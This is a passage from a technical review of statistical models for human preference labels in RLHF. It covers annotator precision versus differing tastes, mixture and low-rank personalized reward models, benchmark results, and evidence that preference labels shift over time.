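Filtering helped when the models differed and had no effect when they were the same. But the simulated users either followed a single reward model or clicked at random, so no two users had different tastes. The method also assumes that $p$ is known and is the same for everyone. A careful user who likes the weaker model's short answers would look inattentive, as would one whose questions are so easy that both models answer them equally well.

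### When a minority looks unreliable

Every model in this section measures reliability by agreement with a shared reward, so a consistent annotator with unusual tastes looks like a careless one with ordinary tastes. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), for instance, infers a "true preference" for each comparison and a reliability for each annotator, then weights the training data by those reliabilities. Xie and colleagues state that they treat disagreement as a difference in expertise, not preference. This assumption is reasonable for judging reading levels, but much less so for judging chatbot responses.

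Suppose 80% of annotators care only about how detailed a response is, with weight 1, and 20% care only about how plainly it is written, with weight 3. The two features are independent and Gaussian, each with variance 1. Plain writing has $0.6/0.8 = 0.75$ times the weight of detail in the average reward, but only 0.42 times the weight of detail in the pooled model.

A precision model that starts from that pooled fit assigns precisions of about 0.89 to the majority and 0.57 to the minority, because the minority agrees with the fit less. Refitting the rewards with these precisions lowers the relative weight of plain writing to 0.27, and the next round lowers it to 0.16. The process continues until plain writing has no weight and the minority has a precision of zero, which means the model treats the minority's choices as random even though they are the most consistent in the dataset.

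If the second group makes up only 40% of annotators, its stronger preferences still dominate the fit, and the model gives the other 60% a precision of zero. Whether the larger or the smaller group dominates, the model fits that group's preferences instead of averaging the two. Real groups usually agree about some things, such as correctness, so the minority would normally keep some weight.

Allowing negative precisions creates a different error. If 20% of annotators have preferences exactly opposite to the rest, the precision model reverses their labels and counts them as extra support for the majority. For a pair where the majority's reward difference is 1, the average difference across all annotators is 0.6. The pooled model estimates 0.57, and the precision model estimates 1.

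Several checks can help distinguish unusual tastes from carelessness:

- **Repeat some comparisons.** On a pair that differs by 1 in plainness, a member of the minority above would contradict themselves 9% of the time. A random clicker would do so 50% of the time.
- **Compare the low-precision annotators with each other.** Two members of that minority would agree on the same pair 91% of the time, and two random clickers only 50%.
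- **Ask questions with a clear right answer.** Someone who passes these but has a low precision elsewhere probably has a different taste.
- **Estimate precision separately by topic.** Carelessness should show up everywhere, but a difference in taste may appear only on, say, religion or politics.

A single precision per person can't show how that person's reliability varies between topics. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes newer models in which precision depends on the type of question or on the annotator's characteristics. These models can reveal where someone departs from the consensus, but they still treat the departure as noise, unlike models that give each annotator a personal reward function.

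Agreement between annotators also doesn't prove quality. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used Rasch models to examine how language models rate hate speech. The models agreed closely on a question about violence, but the steps of the rating scale were out of order, so a higher rating did not reliably mean a more extreme comment. They also checked whether raters' severity changed with the group a comment targeted. This check could be adapted to find topic-specific tastes in pairwise data.

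Even annotators who contradict themselves may be careful. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that labels range from stable preferences to answers with no preference behind them. A careful annotator with no view on a question may answer it differently each time, and a precision model would then wrongly discount their labels on questions where they do have a view.

### Strength or precision

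Suppose one annotator chooses response A over response B 88% of the time and a second annotator does so 62% of the time. The first may be four times as precise, or may prefer A four times as strongly. Both explanations give $\beta_s\Delta_s = 2$ for the first annotator and 0.5 for the second, so collecting more comparisons or repeating the same ones cannot separate them. Cai and Li's model has the same ambiguity. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive ($\rho_s = 1$) with $p = 0.6$ or barely attentive ($\rho_s = 0.2$) with $p = 1$.

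The choice of explanation can change which response is better on average. Imagine that 60% of annotators choose the first response 62% of the time, and the other 40% choose it 12% of the time. The log-odds are 0.5 and −2. If these reflect strength of preference, the average reward difference is

$$0.6 \times 0.5 - 0.4 \times 2 = -0.5,$$

and the second response is better. If the second group is instead four times as precise and both groups care equally, dividing by precisions of 0.5 and 2 gives differences of 1 and −1. The average is then +0.2, and the first response is better.

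In the drift-diffusion model, response times can separate the strength of an annotator's preference from their caution in answering, but only if everyone's evidence is equally noisy. A developer could also estimate each annotator's precision from factual questions, where tastes shouldn't matter, and use it to correct their other labels. This assumes that people are as careful when giving an opinion as when checking a fact.

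## Modelling annotators who want different things

A precision model assumes everyone has the same reward function, so it treats an unusual taste as carelessness. The alternative is to let reward functions differ between annotators. The simplest version sorts annotators into a few types. Other models assume a continuous spread of tastes, give each person their own weights on shared features, or fit a separate reward function for each person. The more freely tastes can vary, the more labels the model needs from each person.

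### A few types of annotator

Suppose there are $K$ types of annotator, type $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the population, and everyone of that type has the reward $r_k$. The probability of all of annotator $s$'s labels is

$$L_s = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \prod_{i} \sigma\big(r_k(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r_k(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

The product over the annotator's labels is inside the sum over types because a person keeps the same type throughout. With only one label per person, annotator IDs add no information, and the types often can't be identified from anonymous pairs.

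An EM algorithm, like the one Cai and Li used to estimate attentiveness, fits this model:

1. Guess the shares and the rewards. The guessed rewards must differ between types, or the types will never separate.
2. Calculate the probability $q_{sk}$ that annotator $s$ belongs to type $k$. This is $\pi_k$ times that type's product, divided by $L_s$.
3. Refit each $r_k$ as an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, with annotator $s$'s labels weighted by $q_{sk}$. Set $\pi_k$ to the average of $q_{sk}$ over annotators.
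4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the likelihood stops rising.

For example, suppose type 1 makes up 60% of annotators and someone has given three labels. Under type 1's reward, the chosen responses were better by 2, 1 and −1, so the labels have probability $0.88 \times 0.73 \times 0.27 = 0.173$. Under type 2's reward they were better by −1, 0 and 1, which gives $0.27 \times 0.50 \times 0.73 = 0.098$. The annotator belongs to type 1 with probability

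$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.173}{0.6 \times 0.173 + 0.4 \times 0.098} = 73\%.$$

The likelihood can have several peaks, so analysts usually run the algorithm from several starting points. They can choose $K$ by checking which number of types best predicts held-out labels.

The number of labels needed to identify an annotator's type depends on how often the types disagree. If two equally common types have reward differences of 1 and −1 on a pair, each choice multiplies the odds of the type it favours by $e$, or about 2.7. Someone who sides with type 1 on seven of ten such pairs belongs to type 1 with 98% probability. But if the types disagree on only one pair in ten, the median PRISM annotator, with 19 comparisons, has judged only about two pairs that help distinguish them.

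*Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2015) groups annotators before fitting any rewards. For each annotator, the algorithm scores every item by how many times the annotator chose it minus how many times they rejected it. Someone who picks A over B, A over C and C over B gives A a score of 2, B −2 and C 0. The algorithm clusters annotators by these scores, then fits one Bradley-Terry model per cluster.

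Net wins work better than the raw comparisons because they are much less noisy. With 100 items there are 4,950 possible pairs, so two people of the same type may have no pairs in common, but each person's net wins have only 100 entries, one per item. Wu and colleagues show that using net wins roughly preserves the distance between types and divides the noise by about the square root of the number of items, which is 10 in this example.

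For $m$ items and $n$ people divided into $r$ equally large types, the method provably gives accurate rewards for almost everyone if each type supplies about $r\max(m,n)\log m\,\log^2 n$ comparisons. If there are as many people as items, each person needs to supply about $r^2$ comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. Placing a few people in the wrong cluster does little harm to that cluster's reward.

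The method assumes that everyone chooses from the same list of items, but a response in training data usually appears in only one comparison. An analyst could instead add up, for each person, the differences in features between the chosen and rejected responses. This sum equals the person's net wins for each item when every item is its own feature.

Types can also be defined around one person at a time. Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, borrow labels from annotators whose estimated feature weights are close to the target person's. With $d$ features, the bound on the resulting loss of reward is proportional to

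$$\frac{\sqrt d\,\big(1 + \gamma\sqrt{N_1}\big)}{\sqrt\lambda}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the threshold for counting two people as similar, $N_1$ is the number of labels borrowed from people whose tastes differ, and $\lambda$ measures how much information the combined labels give about the least-covered direction of taste. A looser threshold raises $\lambda$ but also includes more people whose tastes differ. In tests on synthetic data and on comparisons of Reddit summaries, this method's loss was 61% smaller than that of k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

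### A continuous distribution of tastes

People rarely fall into neat groups. Economists who study travel and shopping often use mixed logit, which replaces the list of types with a probability distribution $f$ over feature weights:

$$L_s = \int \prod_i \sigma\big(\eta^\top \delta_i\big)\, f(\eta)\, d\eta,$$

where $\delta_i$ is the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. The integral rarely has an exact solution, so the analyst draws many sets of weights from $f$, calculates the product for each, and takes the average. The parameters of $f$ that make the labels most likely describe the whole population.

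If $f$ is Gaussian, its mean gives the average reward and its covariance shows which tastes go together. The covariance of 4,096 features has more than eight million distinct entries, so the method needs a short list of features. The result also depends on the shape assumed for $f$. Fitting a single Gaussian to two opposed camps, for instance, would make most people look moderate.

MixDPO, the method of Imai and colleagues, uses a much simpler version to train language models. Only the overall strength of preference $\beta$ varies, and its distribution is either log-normal or gamma. The loss for one comparison is

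$$-\log \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[\sigma(\beta\,\Delta r)\big],$$

where $\Delta r$ is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Because $\beta$ is always positive, nobody can prefer the response with the lower reward except by chance. The loss also averages over $\beta$ separately for every comparison, so it doesn't use annotator IDs.

The main effect is to reduce the influence of surprising labels on training. Suppose $\beta$ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2, and an annotator picks a response whose reward is 3 lower. With $\beta$ fixed at the mean of 1.25, the slope of the loss is 1.22. Under the mixture it is 0.43, because the label probably reflects a weak preference.

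Imai and colleagues compared MixDPO with ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO). GPT-4-Turbo judged how often each trained model's responses beat those of its starting point:

| Data and model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia 2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama 1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia 2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
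| Community Alignment, Llama 1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| HH, Pythia 2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| HH, Llama 1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

The log-normal version did at least as well as DPO everywhere, although its gain was statistically significant only for Pythia on PRISM. The gamma version had both the largest gains and the largest losses. MixDPO learns the average strength as well as the spread, while the DPO runs fixed $\beta$ at 0.1. A better average may therefore explain part of the improvement.

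The team also proposes the learned variance of $\beta$ as a measure of how much preferences vary in a dataset. This variance was generally highest for Community Alignment and lowest for HH. But a population with opposed tastes also produces choice rates closer to 50%, so the variance can't show whether people's preferences differ in strength or in direction.

### Shared features with personal weights

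A more flexible approach learns the features from the labels and gives every annotator their own weights:

$$r_s(x,y) = \eta_s^\top \phi(x,y).$$

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single output of a reward model with $d$ outputs, one per feature. Training fits the features and each annotator's weights on them together, by maximising the usual log-likelihood with each label matched to the annotator who gave it. Nobody has to name the features or explain their own preferences.

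The features must come from training that distinguishes between people. Barreto and colleagues refitted only the last layer of a trained pooled model to each new person, and the refitted model predicted that person's choices no better than the pooled model did. If half the annotators like a feature and half dislike it, tracking that feature does not improve the pooled model's predictions.

Adding a new person then only requires fitting their $d$ weights, since the features are frozen. The log-likelihood is $\sum_i \log\sigma(\eta^\top\delta_i)$, as in a logistic regression with $d$ predictors. It is concave, so a standard solver finds the best weights quickly. In one of the team's models, $d$ is 32, while the shared part has about two billion parameters.

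For a small example, suppose the two features are detail and plainness, and a new annotator has judged four pairs:

| Comparison | Detail, chosen minus rejected | Plainness, chosen minus rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | +1 |
| 2 | −2 | +1 |
| 3 | 0 | +1 |
| 4 | +1 | 0 |

Weights of 1 for detail and 3 for plainness would predict all four choices correctly. So would weights of 10 and 30, with more confidence, so the best-fitting weights are infinite. As with precisions, the remedy is shrinkage. Suppose that a mixed logit fit found average weights of 1 for detail and 0 for plainness, each with a variance of 1 across annotators. The analyst then maximises

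$$\sum_{i=1}^{4}\log\sigma\big(\eta^\top\delta_i\big) - \tfrac12(\eta_1 - 1)^2 - \tfrac12\eta_2^2.$$

The fitted weights are 0.30 for detail and 1.00 for plainness, which give the four choices probabilities of 67%, 60%, 73% and 57%. For the three choices that favoured plainness, the amounts by which the probabilities fall short of 1 add up to 1.00, which exactly balances the penalty pulling the plainness weight towards zero.

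In a new pair, the first response has 1 more unit of detail and 1 less of plainness. An annotator with average weights would choose it 73% of the time. The personal weights give a reward difference of −0.70 and a probability of 33%. Four labels have reversed the prediction, but only tentatively, because the standard deviation of the reward difference is about 0.87.

### More annotators or more labels from each

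Barreto and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a model's loss on its training labels can be from its expected loss across the population, including people who gave no labels. With $m$ annotators and $n$ labels from each, the gap is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18\,g\,m\left(\frac{A}{n} + B\right)}\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

The loss is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. $A$ is the variance of the loss among one person's labels, and $B$ is the variance of the average loss between people. More labels per person shrink only $A$, while more people shrink the effect of both. With $A = 0.04$, $B = 0.01$ and 95% confidence, the bound is:

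| Annotators | Labels from each | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 100 | Unlimited | 0.042 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.027 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |

With 100 annotators, even unlimited further labels from the same people would barely lower the bound, but adding another 100 people would lower it by more than a third. For a fixed total number of labels, the bound is lowest when each annotator gives only one.

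A developer shouldn't take that last result literally, because the bound only shows how well an existing model's training loss predicts its loss on other people. It doesn't show whether the model has learned anything about individual tastes, which it can't do from one label per annotator. A sensible approach is to recruit many annotators and ask each for enough comparisons to estimate their weights. In the team's simulations, 30 comparisons were enough to adapt well to a new person.

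### Other ways to infer a new person's weights

Models with shared features are called low-rank because a table of every annotator's reward for every response can be reconstructed from a few numbers per annotator and a few per response. These models differ mainly in how they estimate a new annotator's numbers.

Logistic regression estimates the newcomer's weights from only their own labels, plus any penalty. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Lee, Sun and Liu, 2024) instead predicts the weights from known attributes such as age and education, so it can make predictions for someone who has given no labels. The reward is $z_s^\top\Theta\,\phi(x,y)$, where $z_s$ lists the attributes. With 20 attributes and 4,096 features, the matrix $\Theta$ has 81,920 entries, but restricting it to rank 3 cuts the parameter count to about 12,300.

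This approach only works if attributes predict taste, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. Raj tested whether six demographic attributes explained how PRISM annotators used the rating scale. The only clear link was between gender and a person's offset, and gender explained less than 2% of the variation. How people use a scale is different from their taste, but the result suggests that demographic groups are a poor substitute for data about individuals.

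Variational methods train a neural network to turn a person's comparisons into a probability distribution over tastes. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) describes VRF, in which the network makes a Gaussian estimate from each comparison. VRF then combines the estimates, giving more weight to the more certain ones. If one comparison gives an estimate of 0.2 with variance 1 and another gives 0.8 with variance 0.25, the combined estimate is 0.68 with variance 0.2.

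VRF then measures the distance from this distribution to a small set of learned preference styles, each with its own reward. Closer styles get larger weights, and all weights are positive and add up to 1. A person who dislikes what one style rewards can therefore be represented only if another style rewards the opposite.

When the styles disagree about a pair, VRF's prediction moves closer to 50%. If the weighted average of the styles' reward differences is $\mu$ and the variance is $v$, the predicted probability is $\sigma\big(\mu/\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}\big)$. The same formula can account for uncertainty in a logistic regression. In the four-label example, this adjustment changes the predicted probability from 33% to 35%.

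Graph-based methods connect annotators through the responses they have judged in common. *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) builds a network that links annotators to the responses they chose or rejected, then learns an embedding (a list of numbers) for each annotator. A newcomer's embedding is an average of the embeddings of annotators who chose some of the same responses, weighted by how well each annotator's predicted preferences match the newcomer's labels.

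At the method's neutral setting, a neighbour whose model gives each of the newcomer's four choices a probability of 0.8 gets $(0.8/0.4)^4 = 16$ times the weight of one whose model gives each a probability of 0.4. This is the same calculation as step 2 of the EM algorithm, with every neighbour treated as a type.

The graph requires annotators to have judged some of the same pairs. Choi and colleagues simulated 10,000 people who all judged pairs from a shared pool of about 26,000. In PRISM, each prompt has only one annotator, so the graph would have essentially no links between people. The Community Alignment prompts that many people judged would be more suitable.

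### A separate reward for each person

The most flexible model fits an unrestricted reward to each annotator. Choi and colleagues tried this with simulated people, using labels that their graph model had predicted with 85% to 90% accuracy. The separate models chose the right response 58.1% of the time with two groups of users and 55.3% with four. A shared model with personal embeddings scored 62.8% and 62.3% when trained on predicted labels. The test of separate models covered only ten people per group, but it suggests that sharing a model across annotators helps even when labels are plentiful.

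Separate models for each annotator also take up a lot of storage. A model with eight billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes, so models for PRISM's 1,500 annotators would take up 24 terabytes. Storing 32 weights per person instead takes 128 bytes each, or 128 megabytes for a million users.

### Accuracy on real annotators

Lee, Kweon and colleagues compared several personalised models on two datasets of human labels, using the same small language model (0.6 billion parameters) for all of them. In the second dataset, annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts, and those in the training set had each supplied 150 labels. The table shows accuracy for annotators who were not in the training set, each of whom supplied a few comparisons for the model to adapt to:

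| Method | How it represents a person | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | No personal information | 60.2% | 60.4% |
| VPL | Variational, without shared styles | 58.8% | 56.7% |
| PAL | Position relative to shared prototypes | 60.8% | 60.6% |
| LoRe | Low-rank weights | 59.7% | 61.0% |
| VRF | Variational, with shared styles | 61.6% | 62.4% |

The best method beat the pooled model by only 1.4 and 2.0 points, and some methods did worse than the pooled model. Results varied by up to about a point between repetitions. Raj trained a pooled model with seven billion parameters on PRISM that reached 64.0% on new annotators, about three points more than a version with half a billion. The test sets differ, but a larger pooled model seems to help at least as much as personalisation.

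Personalisation improved the predicted probabilities more than it improved accuracy. On PRISM, the pooled model's predicted probabilities were off by 8.4 percentage points on average, and VRF's by 2.7. On the Reddit data with 150 labels per person, though, VRF was slightly worse calibrated than the pooled model.

No model can predict annotators' choices with 100% accuracy, because people contradict themselves. If an annotator would choose the better response only 65% of the time, a model that correctly predicts 62% of their choices is close to the best possible. Asking annotators to label the same pairs again would show how much a model could still improve.

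### Accuracy on simulated annotators

Gains are larger with simulated users. Lee, Kweon and colleagues also used PersonalLLM, which builds artificial users from the scores of ten reward models. For new users with very diverse tastes, the pooled model scored 90.5% and VRF scored 95.1%. PReF, another low-rank method, scored 94.4% on users from the training set but 81.1% on new users.

In Barreto and colleagues' main simulation, each user liked or disliked 13 measurable features of the text, such as its length or number of adverbs. After ten comparisons from a new user, their model predicted about 70% of that user's choices. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same ten comparisons in a prompt, did no better than chance, though newer language models might do better.

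Choi and colleagues simulated two groups of users, one valuing helpfulness and the other honesty, and measured accuracy separately on pairs where the groups agreed and pairs where they disagreed. The pooled model was right on 74.5% of the pairs where they agreed and 49.9% of those where they disagreed. VPL, though designed to personalise, scored 72.7% and 50.3%, so it had learned only what the groups had in common. CoPL came close to a model that was given each user's group. Its lead over the other two was much smaller in average accuracy, which was 61.8% for the pooled model, 61.1% for VPL and 63.8% for CoPL.

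### The 75.9% benchmark

Raj cites a score of 75.9% as a sign that even the best reward models serve individuals badly. The score comes from *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which uses 2,830 pairs of responses to personal questions about art, lifestyle and society. Each question came with a list of what its author wanted from an answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that covered the list and one that deliberately avoided it. A reward model scores a point if it ranks the first response higher.

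Gemini 3 Flash also had the highest score, with 75.9% on lifestyle questions, 75.5% on society and 72.4% on art. It beat models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and developers have since released stronger ones. In this test the models saw the question and the responses but nothing about the user, so the scores measure how often a general judge agrees with a person's list. They are not a limit on what personalised models can achieve. Models that saw the list were almost always right.

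The two responses in a pair also differ in general quality. Human raters scored the preferred responses between 4.89 and 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness, and the others between 4.30 and 4.55. A model could therefore score above 50% just by picking the more helpful response.

Ma and colleagues also tested personalised models built on Llama 8B, which scored between 49% and 68%. This is weak evidence against those methods, because the benchmark has only one question per user and the team had to adapt the methods to fit it. Adding a user's past questions to the prompt lowered the scores of general reward models. When a separate model first turned those questions into a list of likely wishes, the scores recovered most of the loss and often rose above their original level.

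### Objections to personal rewards

The most serious objection is that most people supply too few labels. Even with Raj's method, which estimates only two numbers per person, separate fits began to beat the pooled fit only at 20 ratings per person. Shrinking the estimates towards the average lowered this threshold to five ratings, but with about three the pooled fit was still better. A model with 32 weights per person has more to estimate.

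Models address this mainly by sharing structure across annotators. VRF's advantage over PAL on new PRISM annotators was largest, at 1.9 points, when each person had supplied only one comparison. A developer can also choose comparisons that fill gaps in the existing data. Liu and colleagues prove that when the data cover some features badly, one such comparison can be worth up to $d$ ordinary ones, where $d$ is the number of features.

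Shrinkage and shared styles reduce overfitting but can misrepresent annotators with unusual preferences. In Raj's data, shrinkage helped 72% of annotators and hurt 28%. If members of a minority group also label less, shrinkage will make them look more like the majority than they are. A developer should check accuracy for such people separately.

Storage is a minor problem for models with shared features, but computing time can matter more. VRF takes 0.6 milliseconds to infer a person's weights once the language model has processed their comparisons, while methods that optimise the weights take 83 to 114. For a million users, that is ten minutes against roughly 23 to 32 hours. Even the slower methods need little computing compared with training the model.

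Simulations may also exaggerate how much people differ. The accuracy figures for Choi and colleagues' two groups imply that the groups disagreed on about half of the test pairs. Barreto and colleagues argue that simulations can also understate differences. In one experiment they used existing reward models as the users. They expect real individuals to differ more than these models do, because each model already averages over many people. Their method matched or beat the pooled model in most of that experiment's tests, but only on pairs where at least three of the reward models disagreed with the majority.

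So far the results from real annotators support the sceptics, since the gains are only one or two points. But PRISM has few labels per person, and an average over all pairs would hide a large gain on the few pairs people disagree on. A test on Community Alignment that reported results for those pairs separately would be more informative.

### Averaging personal rewards into one

A developer who must serve everyone with one model can still fit personal rewards and average them, as Shirali and colleagues recommend. With shared features, averaging the rewards is the same as averaging the weights:

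$$\bar r(x,y) = \frac1N\sum_{s=1}^{N}\eta_s^\top\phi(x,y) = \bar\eta^\top\phi(x,y).$$

If the model groups annotators into types, the average reward is $\sum_k \pi_k r_k$, where $\pi_k$ is the share of annotators who belong to type $k$ and $r_k$ is that type's reward function. Each annotator should count once, however many labels they gave. The developer needs to average rewards rather than predicted choice probabilities, because averaging the probabilities would reproduce the pooled vote, which is biased against strong preferences.

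In the earlier example with preferences of strength 1 and 5, the pooled model shrank the ratio between the two average weights from 5 to about 1.8. Accurate personal weights recover the ratio of 5. But if the analyst has so few labels that they must shrink everyone's weights halfway towards the pooled fit, the ratio is only about 3.4, so part of the pooled model's error returns.

Shrinking towards the mean of a fitted mixed logit distribution avoids this if the assumed shape is about right. That mean estimates the average weights, so a developer who needs only the average reward doesn't have to calculate each annotator's weights.

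## Evidence that preference labels change over time

The models described so far treat each annotator's reward as fixed. But a large dataset can take months to collect, and the answers to similar comparisons may shift in that time, even if nobody's preferences change.

### Five causes of a shift

With a time $t$ added to the general formula for an annotator's choice, the share of labels that favour the first response is

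$$p_t = \mathbb{E}_{s\,\in\,\text{pool}_t}\Big[\sigma\big(\beta_{s,t}\,[\,r_{s,t}(x,y_1) - r_{s,t}(x,y_2)\,] + h_{s,t}\big)\Big].$$

At least five things can change it:

- People change their minds, so $r_{s,t}$ moves and stays moved. Only this is preference drift.
- People's state changes within a session. Fatigue, practice or upsetting material can alter their precision, their answering habits or, for a while, what they like.
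- The developer changes the instructions or the interface, and annotators apply a different standard.
- Different people do the labelling, so the average covers a different pool.
- The responses change, usually because newer models write them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' jailbreak test suggests that preference labels would change greatly if a project switched from helpfulness to harmlessness instructions halfway through, even if every annotator's values stayed the same.

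### When only the pool changes

Suppose two camps have reward differences of +1 and −1 on a comparison, so their members choose the first response 73.1% and 26.9% of the time. While each camp supplies half the labels, the first response wins 50% of the time and the pooled reward difference is 0. Later, the first camp supplies 70% of the labels:

$$0.7 \times 0.731 + 0.3 \times 0.269 = 0.592, \qquad \log\frac{0.592}{0.408} = 0.37.$$

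The pooled reward difference has moved from 0 to 0.37 although nobody has changed their mind. Anonymous labels would look the same if the pool had stayed at 50/50 and two fifths of the second camp had adopted the first camp's view.

With annotator IDs, an analyst can check whether people who labelled in both periods still answer the same way. If the analyst also knows which camp each annotator belongs to, weighting the first camp's later labels by $0.5/0.7 = 0.71$ and the second's by $0.5/0.3 = 1.67$ returns the estimate to 0. This correction is appropriate only if the people the developer wants to serve are still split 50/50. If they have also moved to 70/30, their average reward difference is 0.4, and the uncorrected estimate is closer to that value than the corrected one.

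Adding one annotator to a small project can substantially change the average label rate. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) describes a labelling round in which two returning annotators marked 30.0% and 24.7% of items as stigmatising, while a newcomer marked 66.7%. Including the newcomer raised the average from 27% to 40%.

### The same questions, days apart

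In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Participants could attend up to five sessions of 60 comparisons, about 45 hours apart on average. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks and 132 completed all five sessions. The results cover the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

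Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new random order each time so that people wouldn't recognise them. For each one, the team counted how often each participant departed from their own more common answer. On average, participants did so 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and least often when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. These figures are easy to underestimate, because even someone who answered by tossing a coin in three sessions would depart from their more common answer only 34% of the time, since that answer is whichever side came up more often.

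Participants were less consistent when the two options scored similarly under their own fitted weights. Keswani and colleagues take this and similar patterns as evidence that the instability is more than random noise. But a Bradley-Terry model with a fixed reward also predicts more changed answers on close comparisons. Under that model, a person's two answers to the same comparison differ 9% of the time when the reward difference is 3, and 47% of the time when it is 0.5. The instability score also combines answers given minutes apart with answers given days apart, so it can't show how much of the instability comes from preferences changing over time.

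The team's second measure is more informative about change. They fitted a logistic model to each person's answers in each session, then checked how often the models from two sessions agreed on 10,000 random comparisons, correcting for chance agreement. If two models agree on 85% of comparisons and chance alone would give 50%, the score is $(0.85-0.50)/(1-0.50) = 0.70$. Scores tended to be lower when the sessions were further apart. Noise of a constant size would not produce that pattern, but the rank correlation between score and time apart was only −0.12.

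Keswani and colleagues then divided participants at the median of each measure:

| Answers | Fitted model | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Relied more on their most important feature |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features and kept changing their weights |

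A median split labels about half the sample unstable no matter how consistent people are, so these group sizes don't show how common instability is. The evidence for changing weights in the last group is also weaker than it looks, because the team measured change with a running total across sessions, which can only go up, even if the changes are just estimation error. The simpler strategies in the first two groups could reflect either fatigue or a more settled view, and the team acknowledges that choices alone can't show which.

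People with unstable preferences were harder to predict. When a separate Bradley-Terry neural network was trained on 80% of each person's answers, its error on the rest was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. For a GPT-2 model trained on half of everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points.

The team also trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. In the group that was unstable on both measures, error rose significantly with the number of comparisons since training for models trained on sessions 1, 3 and 4, but not quite for session 2 ($p = 0.06$). According to their regression for session 1, this group's error rises from about 27% after ten further comparisons to 31% after 200. In the group that was stable on both, it rises from 15% to 17%. The gap between the groups is therefore already 12 points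 after ten comparisons, which noisy answers alone could explain, and it grows by only about two points over the next 190.

There is less evidence about repeated judgements of chatbot responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Ten of them returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons. They preferred the same response in 68% of cases. The rate was 74% when they had first called it much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The overall rate can occur without any change in preferences, because someone who always has an 80% chance of picking their preferred response will give the same answer twice in $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of cases.

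### Inconsistent ratings and the 18.6% figure

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) claim in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many labels don't reflect a settled preference. As evidence, they cite 44 cases in PRISM in which an annotator scored identical responses from the same model to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart. One annotator scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

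After reading the content, the researchers judged that annotators had no preference in 25 of the cases and constructed one on the spot in 14. The team selected the cases because the swings were large, so they show that large swings happen but not how often people change their scores. The wider set of 136 conflicts they came from is even weaker evidence, since only 65 had the same prompt and the same response. In most of the others, the annotator may have just liked one response better.

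The same paper reports that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority's harm judgement on 18.6% of prompts. The ratings come from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximally harmful). Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each person's ratings varied across different prompts on one theme, compared with random sets of that person's ratings. They then repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50.

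Filtering out the less consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts, or 11%. Keeping only the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The published figure probably comes from adding the two counts, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%.

Neither percentage measures change over time, because nobody rated a prompt twice. They show that different people give different verdicts. The more consistent half of raters rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. The word "inconsistent" is also questionable, because the prompts range from benign to clearly harmful by design. A person who distinguishes mild from severe prompts on a theme may vary more than someone who reacts only to the theme. Li and colleagues also aimed to take 64% of the prompts from the middle of the harm scale, where a small shift in ratings can flip a verdict.

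### Changes within a session

Tasks with right answers provide the clearest evidence that performance changes during a working day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also identified nine image labellers who passed attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten points from the first half of their session to the second. These nine may not be typical, because Mou and colleagues were looking for such declines.

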